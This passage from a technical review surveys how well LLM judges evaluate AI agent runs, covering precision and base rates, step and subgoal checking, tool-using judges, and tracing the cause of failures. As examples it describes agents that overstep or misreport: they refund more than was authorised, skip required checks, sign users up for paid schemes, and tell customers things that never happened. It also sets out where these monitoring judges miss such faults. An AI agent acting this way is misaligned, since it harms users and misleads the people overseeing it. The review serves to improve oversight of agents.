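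The trade-off was lower recall, with Opus missing nearly half of the successes. It would have reported a 19% success rate for agents that succeeded 32% of the time. These judges understate success, whereas the GPT-4o judge of 2025 usually overstated it.

The 50% threshold is part of the reason. The last column, AUROC, is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Opus scored 0.933, which means it separated the two groups well. A lower threshold would therefore have recovered some of the missed successes, with some loss of precision.

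Kev-4B is a small decision model, which means that it returns probabilities for set questions without writing any text. At the 50% threshold, it had 88.0% recall, 65.3% precision and a higher F1 than any of the four larger judges. Its higher F1 came from where the threshold happened to lie. When Subramanian raised the threshold to match the precision of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, Kev-4B's recall fell to 29.3%.

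The best of the 14 decision models, pplx-decider 1.2, separated successes from failures about as well as GPT-5.6 with reasoning. It could filter runs cheaply, but it writes no rationale, so another model would have to explain the verdict or draw the lesson for an agent's memory.

The other likely reason for the low recall is missing evidence. The judges received only the first 400 characters of the agent's reasoning at each step and a shortened outline of the last page, with no screenshots. Almost a third of the runs came from VisualWebArena, where a judge may need to see, for example, whether a cereal box has a cartoon character on it. A careful judge without the picture has good reason to withhold a pass. The judges were not also tested with screenshots, so it's unclear how many of the missed successes were due to missing evidence and how many to the threshold.

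Newer models may be less likely to pass a wrong answer because of a false claim that it is correct. In a separate test on chatbot answers, Subramanian added a note to wrong answers claiming that someone had verified them. The note reversed at most 2.3% of these four judges' correct verdicts, but up to 49% for some decision models. An agent's sincere but mistaken account of its own run is subtler than such a note, so this is only weak evidence that newer models no longer make the energy-drink error.

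### Judging steps and subgoals

A pass or fail for the whole run doesn't show how far the agent got. In *OSWorld-Pro*, human annotators labelled each step of computer-use runs on 305 tasks with 2,814 subgoals, and NVIDIA researchers compared GPT-5.6 judges' answers with those labels. They used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" so that the rarer answer counts equally. The human figures come from a second person who labelled the same steps independently.

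| Question about each step | Best-performing judge overall | Second human |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge was nearly as good as a person at recognising finished work. It estimated the share of completed subgoals in a run with an average error of 7 percentage points, compared with 4 for the second human. It was much worse at recognising impossible subgoals, such as one that required a menu option that didn't exist.

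More reasoning made this last problem worse. The human annotators marked 15.3% of cases as infeasible, while the largest GPT-5.6 model marked 9.7% without reasoning and only 5.1% with the most reasoning. But its recognition of completed subgoals rose from 67.8 to 94.3. Such a judge is therefore reliable enough for giving partial credit, but not yet for deciding whether an agent was right to give up.

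People also find these questions less clear-cut. A step that adds a feature to a program but introduces a bug may or may not count as progress, and a menu option can seem missing until someone opens the right submenu. But the human labellers agreed with each other far more often than the judge agreed with them, so ambiguity explains only part of the gap.

### Why the figures differ so much

A judge's precision and accuracy depend partly on the base rate, as the previous section showed. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two judges scored a desktop agent's attempts at 500 tasks. WebJudge, a method designed for web agents, agreed with human experts on 90.0% of the runs, but its F1 was only 77.4% (77.3% in the paper's table).

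The two figures are compatible because successes were rare. Given WebJudge's 50 errors, an F1 of about 77% implies that it correctly passed around 85 runs. Its other 365 or so correct verdicts were rejections of failed runs, which don't count toward F1. A second judge, based on voting, agreed with the experts on 76.6% of runs and had an F1 of 66.5%. If the experts' labels were the same for both judges, the agent succeeded on between 23% and 27% of the tasks. A judge that marked every run as a failure would then have agreed with the experts 73% to 77% of the time, about as often as the voting judge did.

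The table below compares the main results. The specificities are calculated from the published figures, and the last column shows the precision each judge would have if 30% of runs succeeded and its error rates stayed the same.

| Runs and judge | Success rate | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Specificity | Precision at 30% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, GPT-4o (2025) | 27% | 86% | 70% | 83% | 87% | 73% |
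| Web, rule-based checks | 27% | 85% | 84% | 56% | 96% | 86% |
| Phone, Gemini 3 Flash | 53% | 91% | 88% | 96% | 85% | 73% |
| Web, GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 32% | 84% | 81% | 65% | 93% | 80% |
| Web, Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 32% | 84% | 89% | 54% | 97% | 89% |
| Desktop, WebJudge | 23–27% | 90% | 82–100% | 63–73% | 95–100% | 86–100% |

The 18-point difference in precision between the GPT-4o judge and the Gemini judge disappears when both precisions are calculated at the same success rate. The Gemini judge found many more of the successes but was no better at rejecting failures. Wang and colleagues also adapted Lù and colleagues' simple judge for phones. With Qwen2.5-VL as the model, the judge had higher precision on phones than on the web (80% versus 64%), but it was worse at rejecting failures, with a specificity of 73% versus 82%.

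The wording of the question matters too. A judge asked whether an agent "completed the task" must first work out what the task required. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the judge a list of criteria to mark pass or fail. If the user asks for a table at "my usual restaurant", one criterion is that a reservation exists, and others cover the right restaurant, time and party size. The judge also receives the user's profile and the details the user left out of the request, so it can compare the booking with known values. In the Lisbon example, a separate criterion for free cancellation would make the overlooked condition much harder to miss.

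Claude Opus 5 carried out 91.6% of the required operations on average, but it met every criterion in only 47.7% of the tasks. A judge that checked only whether a booking or purchase was completed would have passed many of the tasks in which the agent missed a criterion.

Judges tend to agree closely with people on narrow questions. When Bu and colleagues asked a judge only whether an agent's first thought acknowledged an earlier mistake, it agreed with people on 96% to 97% of samples. But agreement on single criteria is not comparable with agreement on outcomes, because a task can have several criteria. Ning and colleagues use about five per task. A judge that is right on 95% of criteria, with independent errors, would get all five right only 77% of the time.

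The evidence a judge sees and the model it uses both greatly affect its accuracy. The two GPT-5-mini judges of phone runs differed by 14 points in accuracy when one saw screenshots from the whole run and the other saw only the last screen. Changing the model while keeping the method the same changed accuracy by 5.6 to 10.5 points.

Many of these figures also come from people validating a judge they built or intended to use. The testers' own design had the highest precision in the 2025 test and the highest accuracy on phones. Bu and colleagues asked their experts to double-check the judges' verdicts. An expert who has already seen a verdict may be inclined to agree with it, which would raise the 90.0% figure.

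Independent tests suggest that this bias is modest. Pan and colleagues reported that their best WebArena judge agreed with the rule-based checks 80.6% of the time. When Lù and colleagues rebuilt that design with a newer model, it agreed with experts on about 83% of runs. Lù and colleagues' own judge was between 82.8% and 89.3% accurate when Wang and colleagues tested it, close to the 86% it had achieved on web tasks.

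### Unintended side effects

An agent can complete a task and still do damage along the way, such as by buying several products when the user wanted one. So Lù and colleagues separately asked their judges whether the agent took unnecessary actions that could lead to unintended side effects. The experts answered yes for about 72 of the 1,106 runs, or 6.5%.

The GPT-4o judge caught 66 of them, but only because it flagged about 860 runs. Its precision was 7.7%, barely better than flagging runs at random. The most precise judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the final screenshot, flagged about 227 runs. Of those flags, 32 were correct, a precision of 14.1%, and the judge missed 40 other cases. Lù and colleagues suggest such flags could be used to penalise an agent during training, but with the GPT-4o judge, 12 of every 13 penalties would be undeserved.

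The same GPT-4o judge was good at detecting when an agent repeated itself, with 80.4% precision and 96.9% recall. Repetition is visible in the list of actions, but whether a stray click had a side effect depends on the state of the site afterwards, and these judges received at most the first and last pages. The last page seems to help little, since GPT-4o mini's precision on side effects was about 7% with or without it. The word "could" in the question may also lower precision, because almost any unnecessary action could have a side effect.

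The newer models in Subramanian's test did somewhat better, with an F1 between 27% and 34%, compared with 11% to 21% in 2025. But only 19 of the 292 runs had side effects, so each correct flag changes recall by 5 points.

A success verdict does not mean the run was harmless. If an agent books the right room in Lisbon but also signs the user up for a paid loyalty scheme, the judge will probably pass the run, and the agent's memory may then include the sign-up as a step in booking a room. A developer with access to the site's records could catch the sign-up more reliably by comparing them before and after the run.

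## What the judge is shown and how it checks

A developer building a judge must decide what evidence it receives, what question it answers, how often it answers, and whether it can look for more evidence itself. The cheapest judge to run reads only the user's request and the agent's final reply.

### The final reply or the whole run

Mohammadi measured what such a judge can detect, using the scripted customer-support runs described earlier, in which an agent handles refund requests. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and confirm eligibility. It must then refund the exact amount or pass the case to a person, and reply to the customer. The test set has 100 correct runs and 300 runs with a single inserted fault, 50 for each of six fault types.

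Two judges, both built on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, looked for the faults. One read only the request and the reply, while the other read every step, with instructions to check each one against the procedure. Recall here is the share of faulty runs that a judge flagged.

| Inserted fault | Changes the reply? | Reply-only judge: recall | Paired discrimination | Step-checking judge: recall | Paired discrimination |
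|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order twice and never reads the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Stops early | Yes | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

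The first four faults leave the reply unchanged, so the reply-only judge could not have detected them. Its recall on them was still 34% to 76%, because it flagged many replies whether or not anything was wrong.

Paired discrimination corrects for this by taking the judge's flag rate on faulty runs and subtracting its flag rate on the clean runs they came from. With the repeated lookup, the reply-only judge flagged 17 of 50 faulty runs and the same 17 of the 50 clean originals, so its paired discrimination is 0.34 − 0.34 = 0. With the early stops, it flagged all 50 faulty runs and 17 of the originals, which gives 1.00 − 0.34 = 0.66.

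Subtracting the judge's overall false-alarm rate would have overstated how well it detected faults that did not appear in the reply. The judge flagged 109 of the 200 such faults (54.5%) and 33% of all clean runs, but this 21.5-point difference arose because the faults were in runs that it tended to flag anyway. Wrong amounts and skipped eligibility checks can only occur when the agent issues a refund, and the judge flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds but none of the 50 correct replies in three of the scenarios that end without a refund.

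The Lisbon booking has the same problem. The agent promises free cancellation in its reply, just as it would have if it had booked a refundable room. A judge that reads only the reply cannot tell the two runs apart, whatever model it uses.

A judge can reach high recall by flagging almost every run, even if it can't tell bad runs from good ones. An 8-billion-parameter model with the step-checking prompt flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its recall was 99% and its F1 was 0.85, higher than the reply-only judge's 0.71, but its paired discrimination was about zero.

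### What the instruction adds

The step-checking judge and the reply-only judge were given different evidence and different instructions. Mohammadi therefore tested all four combinations of evidence and instructions, using 141 clean runs so that every fault could be compared with its original.

| Evidence | Instruction | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Paired discrimination, reply changed | Clean runs flagged |
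|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 0.00 | +0.46 | 23% |
| Reply only | Check each step | −0.01 | +0.49 | 16% |
| All steps | Judge the reply | +0.69 | +0.60 | 0% |
| All steps | Check each step | +1.00 | +0.53 | 0% |

No instruction helped a judge catch faults that didn't show in the reply if it couldn't see the agent's steps. When it could see them, the instruction mattered for the less obvious faults. A judge that saw every step but was asked only about the reply caught all 100 refunds with a skipped check or a wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 repeated lookups.

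Neither instruction made the model check the reply properly. In one run the agent told the customer, "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no subscription appeared anywhere else in the run. The step-checking judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with 92% confidence. That judge caught nine of the 50 invented promises, and eight of those nine were the same sentence about a voucher. A separate check that compares each claim in the reply with the record might do better, but Mohammadi did not test one.

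The judge took 10.4 seconds per run when it read the steps, compared with 3.5 when it read only the reply. A majority vote of three readings took 30.2 seconds and brought no measurable improvement. These figures come from one simulated support desk and one model, so other judges will have different recall. However, any judge that receives only the request and the reply will have zero recall for faults outside the reply.

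### Screenshots or page text

A text outline lists the labels and controls on a page, while a screenshot also shows layout, colours and pictures. The most precise judge in the 2025 web test read the outline, but it marked the wrong energy drink as correct because it had no picture to check.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two inputs for judges of office tasks, using two models. Screenshots alone worked best for Word documents, and both inputs together worked best for Excel. For PowerPoint, the outline alone did about as well as both together. Extra input can distract a judge, so including both isn't always best. These differences are uncertain, though, because the test had only 24 Word, 38 Excel and 42 PowerPoint runs.

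Neither input shows everything that matters. A document can look correct on screen when the agent never saved it.

### One question or separate criteria

Kwok, Li and colleagues announced a scoring method for judges in April 2026 and described it in full that July in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. Part of the method replaces the question "is this run correct?" with three narrower ones. For coding tasks, the judge scores whether the run meets every requirement, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of errors.

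Pairwise accuracy is how often the judge gives a successful run a higher score than a failed run of the same task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, the judge's pairwise accuracy was between 75.2% and 76.4% with each of the three criteria alone, and 78.3% with their scores averaged.

An average score is suitable for ranking runs but risky for deciding which ones pass. If a judge scores the Lisbon booking 1 for the dates, 1 for the price and 0 for cancellation, the average is 0.67, so the booking would pass at a threshold of 0.5. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. Its judge marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown, and the run succeeds only if every mandatory requirement is met. The judge inspects the application before writing the requirements so that it doesn't invent one about a file or button that doesn't exist.

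Finding good instructions for a judge can take many attempts. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), the chance-corrected agreement (kappa) between an expert-designed judge and human labels rose from near zero to about 0.7 by the 32nd experiment.

### Finer scores and repeated readings

A judge that scores runs from 1 to 5 often gives two runs the same score. On Terminal-Bench, ordinary scoring produced ties in about 27% of comparisons. Kwok and colleagues instead average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the language model assigns to it before writing a score. If the model gives one run a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, that run scores 4.6. Another run with a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4 scores 4.9, whereas an ordinary judge would usually give both runs a 5.

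The full score also averages over the criteria and over repeated readings:

R = (1 / CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g) φ(v_g)

Here C is the number of criteria, K is the number of readings per criterion, p(v_g) is the probability of a particular score and φ(v_g) is its numerical value. Refining the scale from its coarsest setting to 20 levels raised pairwise accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Increasing the number of readings from one to 16 raised it from 74.7% to about 77.5%.

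In one example, finer scores eliminated ties but also led the judge to prefer the wrong run in some comparisons. Two agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. One compared the old and new outputs on the original database. The other compared them on an altered copy, and its solution failed. In 100 comparisons, an ordinary judge on a five-point scale preferred the correct run 12 times and tied 88 times. With probabilities on a 20-level scale, the judge preferred the correct run 77 times and the wrong one 23 times.

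With all the parts combined, Kwok and colleagues reported a pairwise accuracy of 78.9% on Terminal-Bench in April. They had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt each task five times and kept the attempt the judge preferred. This raised the success rate from 81.8% to 86.4%, or about four more tasks out of 89. In the July version, with GPT-5.5 as the agent, the success rate rose from 83.1% to 86.5%. Perfect selection would have reached 92.1%, so the judge's choices added about three of a possible eight tasks.

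The full method takes a lot of computation. The July experiments used 24 readings for every pair of runs, eight for each of three criteria. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which some of the strongest models don't provide. Kwok and colleagues got around this by having GPT-5.5 write the reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Flash produce the score. With one reading, this combination was 80.1% accurate, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own scores.

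### Why pairwise accuracy is a different measure

In a pairwise test, the judge only has to rank two runs correctly, without deciding whether either is good enough. A pairwise accuracy of 78.9% therefore does not mean that the judge would be right about 78.9% of individual runs.

Suppose a judge scores the successful run of an easy task 0.9 and the failed run 0.8, and scores the successful run of a hard task 0.4 and the failed run 0.3. Its pairwise accuracy is 100%, but no single threshold separates the successes from the failures. A threshold of 0.5 classifies two of the four runs correctly, and the best possible threshold classifies three correctly.

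Guessing gives 50% in a pairwise test regardless of how often the agent succeeds, whereas accuracy in a success-or-failure test depends on that rate. Pairwise tests also leave out tasks on which every attempt failed. In real use, a judge asked to choose among five failed attempts will still choose one. If the developer stores that attempt as a successful method, the agent's memory will contain a bad example, even if the judge ranked the attempts correctly.

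AUROC, the measure used earlier for the newer web judges, also compares successes with failures, but from different tasks. A judge can raise its AUROC by recognising which tasks are easy, but this doesn't help when the success and the failure come from the same task.

### Judges that inspect the result

The judges discussed so far all work from a record that someone else selected. Zhuge and colleagues instead gave their judge tools to explore the files an agent had produced. They tested it on DevAI, the programming tasks described earlier. For each requirement, the judge maps the project's files, finds the relevant ones, opens them and decides whether the requirement is met.

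On the work of OpenHands, one of the three coding systems, this judge agreed with the experts' consensus on 90.4% of requirements. An ordinary judge agreed on 60.4%, barely better than marking every requirement as unmet (57%). It found only 11% of requirements met, while the experts' consensus was 43%. On another system, MetaGPT, the ordinary judge agreed on 84.2% and this judge on 88.5%. The gap was much smaller partly because MetaGPT met few requirements, so a strict judge was usually right. Individual experts agreed with the consensus 85% to 89% of the time on average, depending on the system. For the 2025 version of the paper, Zhuge and colleagues had ten more experts check seven tasks, and their majority vote matched the consensus 95% of the time.

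Access to the right files accounted for most of the improvement. On OpenHands, the judge started at 65.0% agreement and reached 76.0% with a map of the project, 82.2% when it could open files, and 90.4% when it could locate the file for each requirement. Giving the judge a memory of its own earlier verdicts made it worse, because one mistaken verdict led to others.

A full evaluation cost $30.58 with the judge that had tools and $29.63 with the ordinary judge, which had to read a lot of irrelevant material. The judge with tools took 118 minutes, compared with 11 for the ordinary judge.

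AJ-Bench tests this approach on more kinds of work. It has 155 tasks and 516 runs, covering web research, files and databases, and office software. For all but the web research, Shi and colleagues replay the agent's actions to recreate the final state of the computer, which the judge can then inspect. With tools, the average F1 rose from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, had the best score without tools, 75.1, which is lower than DeepSeek's score with tools but higher than GPT-5 mini's.

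Half of the office runs were successful, so a judge that passed them all would have an F1 of 66.7. GPT-5 mini scored below that baseline without tools, between 45 and 64, and above it with tools, between 72 and 82.

For DeepSeek, the tools mostly helped it recognise successes:

| Task | Successes passed, without tools | With tools | Failures passed, without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
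| Files | 70% | 91% | 50% | 49% |
| PowerPoint | 46% | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| Excel | 72% | 79% | 33% | 19% |
| In-depth web research | 51% | 83% | 21% | 36% |

When DeepSeek judged file tasks with tools, it still passed half of the failed runs. If 30% of runs succeeded in actual use, fewer than half of the runs it passed would be real successes. On web research, where each item in an answer is labeled separately, giving it tools made it pass more wrong items.

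Shi and colleagues attribute most of DeepSeek's errors as a judge to misreading what a tool returned or drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. In one task, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but it left one copy of each behind. The judge found the remaining copies and noted that the instruction could require moving every copy, but accepted the agent's interpretation as "defensible". Tools can also make a judge worse overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7 with tools.

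More reasoning effort did not reliably help either. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 with low effort, 76.0 with medium and 73.8 with high. Allowing more rounds of inspection did help, especially when the judge had started with very few.

### Rules for what counts as evidence

Sun and colleagues' judge addresses some of these errors with fixed rules. To mark a requirement as met, the judge needs evidence beyond the agent's claim of success, such as a saved file or a screenshot taken after the action. It needs evidence from separate checks to mark a requirement as unmet. If the evidence is insufficient, it can abstain.

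Sun and colleagues compared this judge with one that only read the record, using Gemini 3 Flash for both. Abstentions count as failures in the accuracy figures below.

| Tasks | Judge | Accuracy | Recall | Failures passed | Runs decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android phone | Reads the record | 78.4% | 69.7% | 15.4% | 100% |
| Android phone | Inspects the device | 90.5% | 87.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
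| Desktop | Reads the record | 73.4% | 75.0% | 27.9% | 100% |
| Desktop | Inspects the computer | 79.5% | 71.3% | 13.9% | 78% |

Inspection halved the share of failed runs that the judge passed, but it also led the judge to abstain on about a fifth of runs. The true labels came from the benchmarks' rule-based checks, which also examine the final state and can be too strict.

### Which judge suits which task

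For tasks with a required procedure, such as refunds, the judge needs to see every step and be told to check each one. When the user depends on what the agent says, the reply also needs a separate check. In Mohammadi's 60 runs by a real agent, the reply-only judge caught 11 of the 13 early stops, while the step-checking judge caught six. But the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the other 47 runs, compared with four for the step-checking judge, so the reply-only judge is more useful as an additional check than as a replacement.

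The best evidence suggests that judges score documents and slides more reliably when they can open the finished file. With tools, GPT-5 mini's F1 rose by 31 points on PowerPoint, 24 on Word and 18 on Excel, but by only 2 on databases. For files and databases, a rule-based check is preferable where a developer can write one. Otherwise, Sun and colleagues' results support using a judge that reads the saved state under strict rules of evidence. DeepSeek, when given tools but no such rules, wrongly passed about half of the file runs that had failed.

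A judge can inspect the result only if the system still exists and the judge can examine it without changing it. Replaying the Lisbon run on a live site would book a second room, but a judge with read-only access to the reservation could check the cancellation terms. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a compromise in which the judge starts from the record and interacts with the environment only when it needs to, which could also save time on easy runs.

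When an agent can attempt the same task several times, comparing the attempts with fine-grained scores is a good way to choose one, as the Terminal-Bench results show. A developer who stores lessons from single runs instead needs a verdict on each run. For this, a judge that passes a run only if it meets every one of a set of separate requirements works better than one that averages scores. It also helps if the judge can abstain, because storing nothing from an undecided run avoids recording a bad method or a warning against a good one.

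## How well judges find the cause of a failure

A developer can't tell from a failure verdict which agent and step caused the failure. Who&When, a May 2025 dataset by Zhang and colleagues, tests whether judges can find the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

In an invented example, a user with a budget of €1,000 asks a team of agents whether that will pay for four double rooms for three nights.

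| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the researcher for the price of a double room |
| 2 | Researcher | Opens the hotel's page, which lists €60 per person per night, and reports €60 per room |
| 3 | Planner | Passes the price to the analyst |
| 4 | Analyst | Multiplies €60 by four rooms and three nights and gets €720 |
| 5 | Checker | Confirms that €720 is less than €1,000 |
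| 6 | Planner | Tells the user that the rooms cost €720 and fit the budget |

The rooms cost €1,440. The user sees the error at step 6, but the wrong total, €720, first appears at step 4. The analyst multiplied correctly but used the wrong price, which the researcher had reported at step 2, and would get €720 again from that price. Correcting the total at step 4 would save the run, but so would correcting the price at step 2, which is earlier. If the researcher had reported €120 per room, the other agents could have reached the right answer without further help. A developer who rewrote the analyst's instructions would be fixing the wrong agent.

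### Three ways to ask the judge

Zhang and colleagues tested three procedures. In the all-at-once procedure, the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step in a single call. In the step-by-step procedure, the judge reads the log one step at a time, checks after each step whether the decisive mistake has just occurred, and stops the first time it decides that it has. In binary search, the judge chooses which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left. On a 29-step log, binary search takes about five calls and step-by-step takes up to 29.

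Each procedure has an obvious weakness. A step-by-step judge has to decide about the €60 before seeing what the error leads to. An all-at-once judge sees the consequences but must find one step in a long text. Binary search can't recover if the judge picks the wrong half early.

For the Who&When dataset, Zhang and colleagues had experts label 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method in 2025 identified the agent responsible in 53.5% of failures but the step at fault in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than guessing. Judges were generally better at identifying the agent when they read the whole log at once, and better at identifying the step when they read the log one step at a time.

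### Accuracy in 2026

Current models are much better at finding the cause of a failure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues prompted five of them on part of Who&When. The short logs average nine steps and the long ones 29.

| Judge | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
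| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The percentages imply 63 short logs and 28 long ones. One long log therefore changes a score by 3.6 points, so the models' ranking is weak evidence of which is better. Across all 91 logs, Opus 5 named the right agent 71% of the time and the right step 46% of the time.

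Specialised methods also improved on the 2025 results. *AgenTracer*, presented at a 2026 conference, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to trace failures, and the model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%. In *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) had the judge narrow the log to the stretch containing the failure before picking the step, which improved step accuracy by up to 24.27%. Neither result shows that these methods outperform the newer models in the table.

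Some of the remaining errors come from missing evidence. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it was given. In the hotel example, such a log would show the researcher reporting €60 but not the words "per person". In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers can't reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the Who&When failures from such logs. They collected 220 failures with complete records, including each agent's inputs and a description of the system. A judge that could search these records named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description, these figures fell to 54% and 17%.

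With complete records, all-at-once was the most accurate of the three original procedures. It identified the step that caused the failure in 28.1% of cases, compared with 16.7% for step-by-step and 12.9% for binary search. These judges were also given the correct answer to the task, which a developer often doesn't have. When Chen and colleagues withheld it, the searching judge's step accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.1%.

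### Benchmarks that give the answer away

Labelling failures by hand is slow, so newer benchmarks create them. *Who&When Pro* (2026) has 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly, inserting an error and letting the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps an inserted error only if it turns success into failure, so the label for the cause doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

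But inserted errors can be easy to recognise without understanding the run. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step without seeing the others. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs of a text-game agent called ALFAgent, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs from another system. In 310 of the ALFAgent runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error, so looking for the last step with reasoning was enough to find it.

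Prompted judges relied little on these clues. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found 56% to 59% of the ALFAgent errors. Models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels found nearly all the errors, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. The same change lowered the scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 by at most nine points.

The difference also appears on AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes inserted errors with natural ones. The word-based classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. A developer choosing a trained failure tracer should therefore check its accuracy on natural failures. AgenTracer's training data included inserted errors, but its gain on Who&When was on natural errors, so it must have learned more than how to spot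 insertions.

### Finding every error in a run

A run can contain many errors that didn't cause it to fail. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) asked judges to find every error in a run. Their annotators marked 841 errors in 148 logs of web research and bug fixing, nearly six per log, and gave each one a location and a category, such as choosing the wrong tool. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 11% on getting both right.

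Judges identify errors much more accurately when the log is divided up. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), Madvil, Dym and colleagues at the evaluation company Deepchecks had GPT-5.4 check each model call and tool call separately, and added judges for problems that show up only across the whole run. Of the errors this system reported, 61.6% matched a label in both location and category on the research logs, and 63.8% on the coding logs. When the same model read each log in one go, it scored 14.6% and 1.4%. Missed errors don't lower these scores.

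*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* measures the share of labelled errors that judges catch. It uses six specialised judges, each checking one aspect of an agent's run, such as whether the agent followed its plan or called its tools correctly. On 59 research logs from TRAIL, judges built on Claude Sonnet 4 and given a description of how the agents were organised caught 267 of 281 errors (95%) and cited the right location for 241 (86%). With the same description, TRAIL's own judge caught 154 errors and located 138. Without the description, TRAIL's judge located 87.

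An error counted as caught if any of the six judges found it, which raises recall but risks more false alarms. The plan-following judge caught 89% of the errors in its area, but only 51% of its detections were correct. The tool-calling judge caught 97% with 88% precision, but cited the right location for only 41%. Human reviewers decided whether each judge's output matched a label, and they may have been generous. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the specialised judges received worked examples from the other half of the research logs.

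Neither system identifies which of the roughly six errors in a run was decisive. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) used TRAIL to test whether a judge could find a single labelled step in each log. GPT-4o, now an old model, never identified the exact step and came within two steps of it in 18% of logs. Always guessing the middle step was right in 10% of the research logs.

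### What a model encodes but doesn't say

A judge may name the wrong step because it can't identify which one caused the failure, or because it has that information but doesn't use it in its answer. Zheng, Wu and colleagues investigated this in seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, whose activations they could read. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

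They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. For each step in a log, the probe takes the activations at the step's last token, rescales them to x and computes a score:

s(x) = w · x + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the decisive steps in labelled logs score highly. It doesn't change the language model. On a new log, the probe picks the step with the highest score.

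The probes found the decisive step far more often than prompting the models did. The table shows the published results averaged over the seven models, using the best of three prompting procedures for each model.

| Method | Step accuracy, short logs | Step accuracy, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompt | 18% | 8% |
| Grafting | 31% | 21% |
| Linear probe | 43% | 24% |

Grafting is a way of getting this information into the model's answer. It works on attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier parts of a text. Using labelled logs, the method first finds up to five "locator" heads, which most often focus on the decisive step. It then finds up to five "writer" heads, which contribute most to the step number the model gives as its answer. On a new log, the locators vote for a step, and the method adds a push towards that step's number to each writer:

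zᵢ ← zᵢ + β (‖z‖ / ‖vᵢ‖) vᵢ

Here zᵢ is the writer's value, vᵢ is the direction that favours the chosen number, ‖z‖ is the size of the heads' combined output, and β sets the strength of the push. The method works on a new log without labelling it or retraining the model.

Grafting raised step accuracy by about 13 points on both sets of logs, but the gain varied. On long logs, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 7.1% to 10.7%, a difference of one log out of 28.

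Zheng and colleagues conclude that models hold more information than their answers show. That may be too strong because, unlike the prompted models, the probes were trained on labelled failures, which could explain some of the gap. A probe may also pick up surface clues. When Xu and Gao tested one on another Qwen model, it found 77.8% of inserted errors but only 30.9% of natural ones. Grafting is better evidence because it uses the model's own attention to change the answer, but it also needs labels to choose the attention heads.

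Grafting could help a developer who has to run a small judge locally. Even with grafting, the small models averaged 31% on short logs, compared with 52% for GPT-5.6 Terra with a prompt. The method also needs access to a model's internals, which the developers of the strongest models don't provide.

### More than one defensible answer

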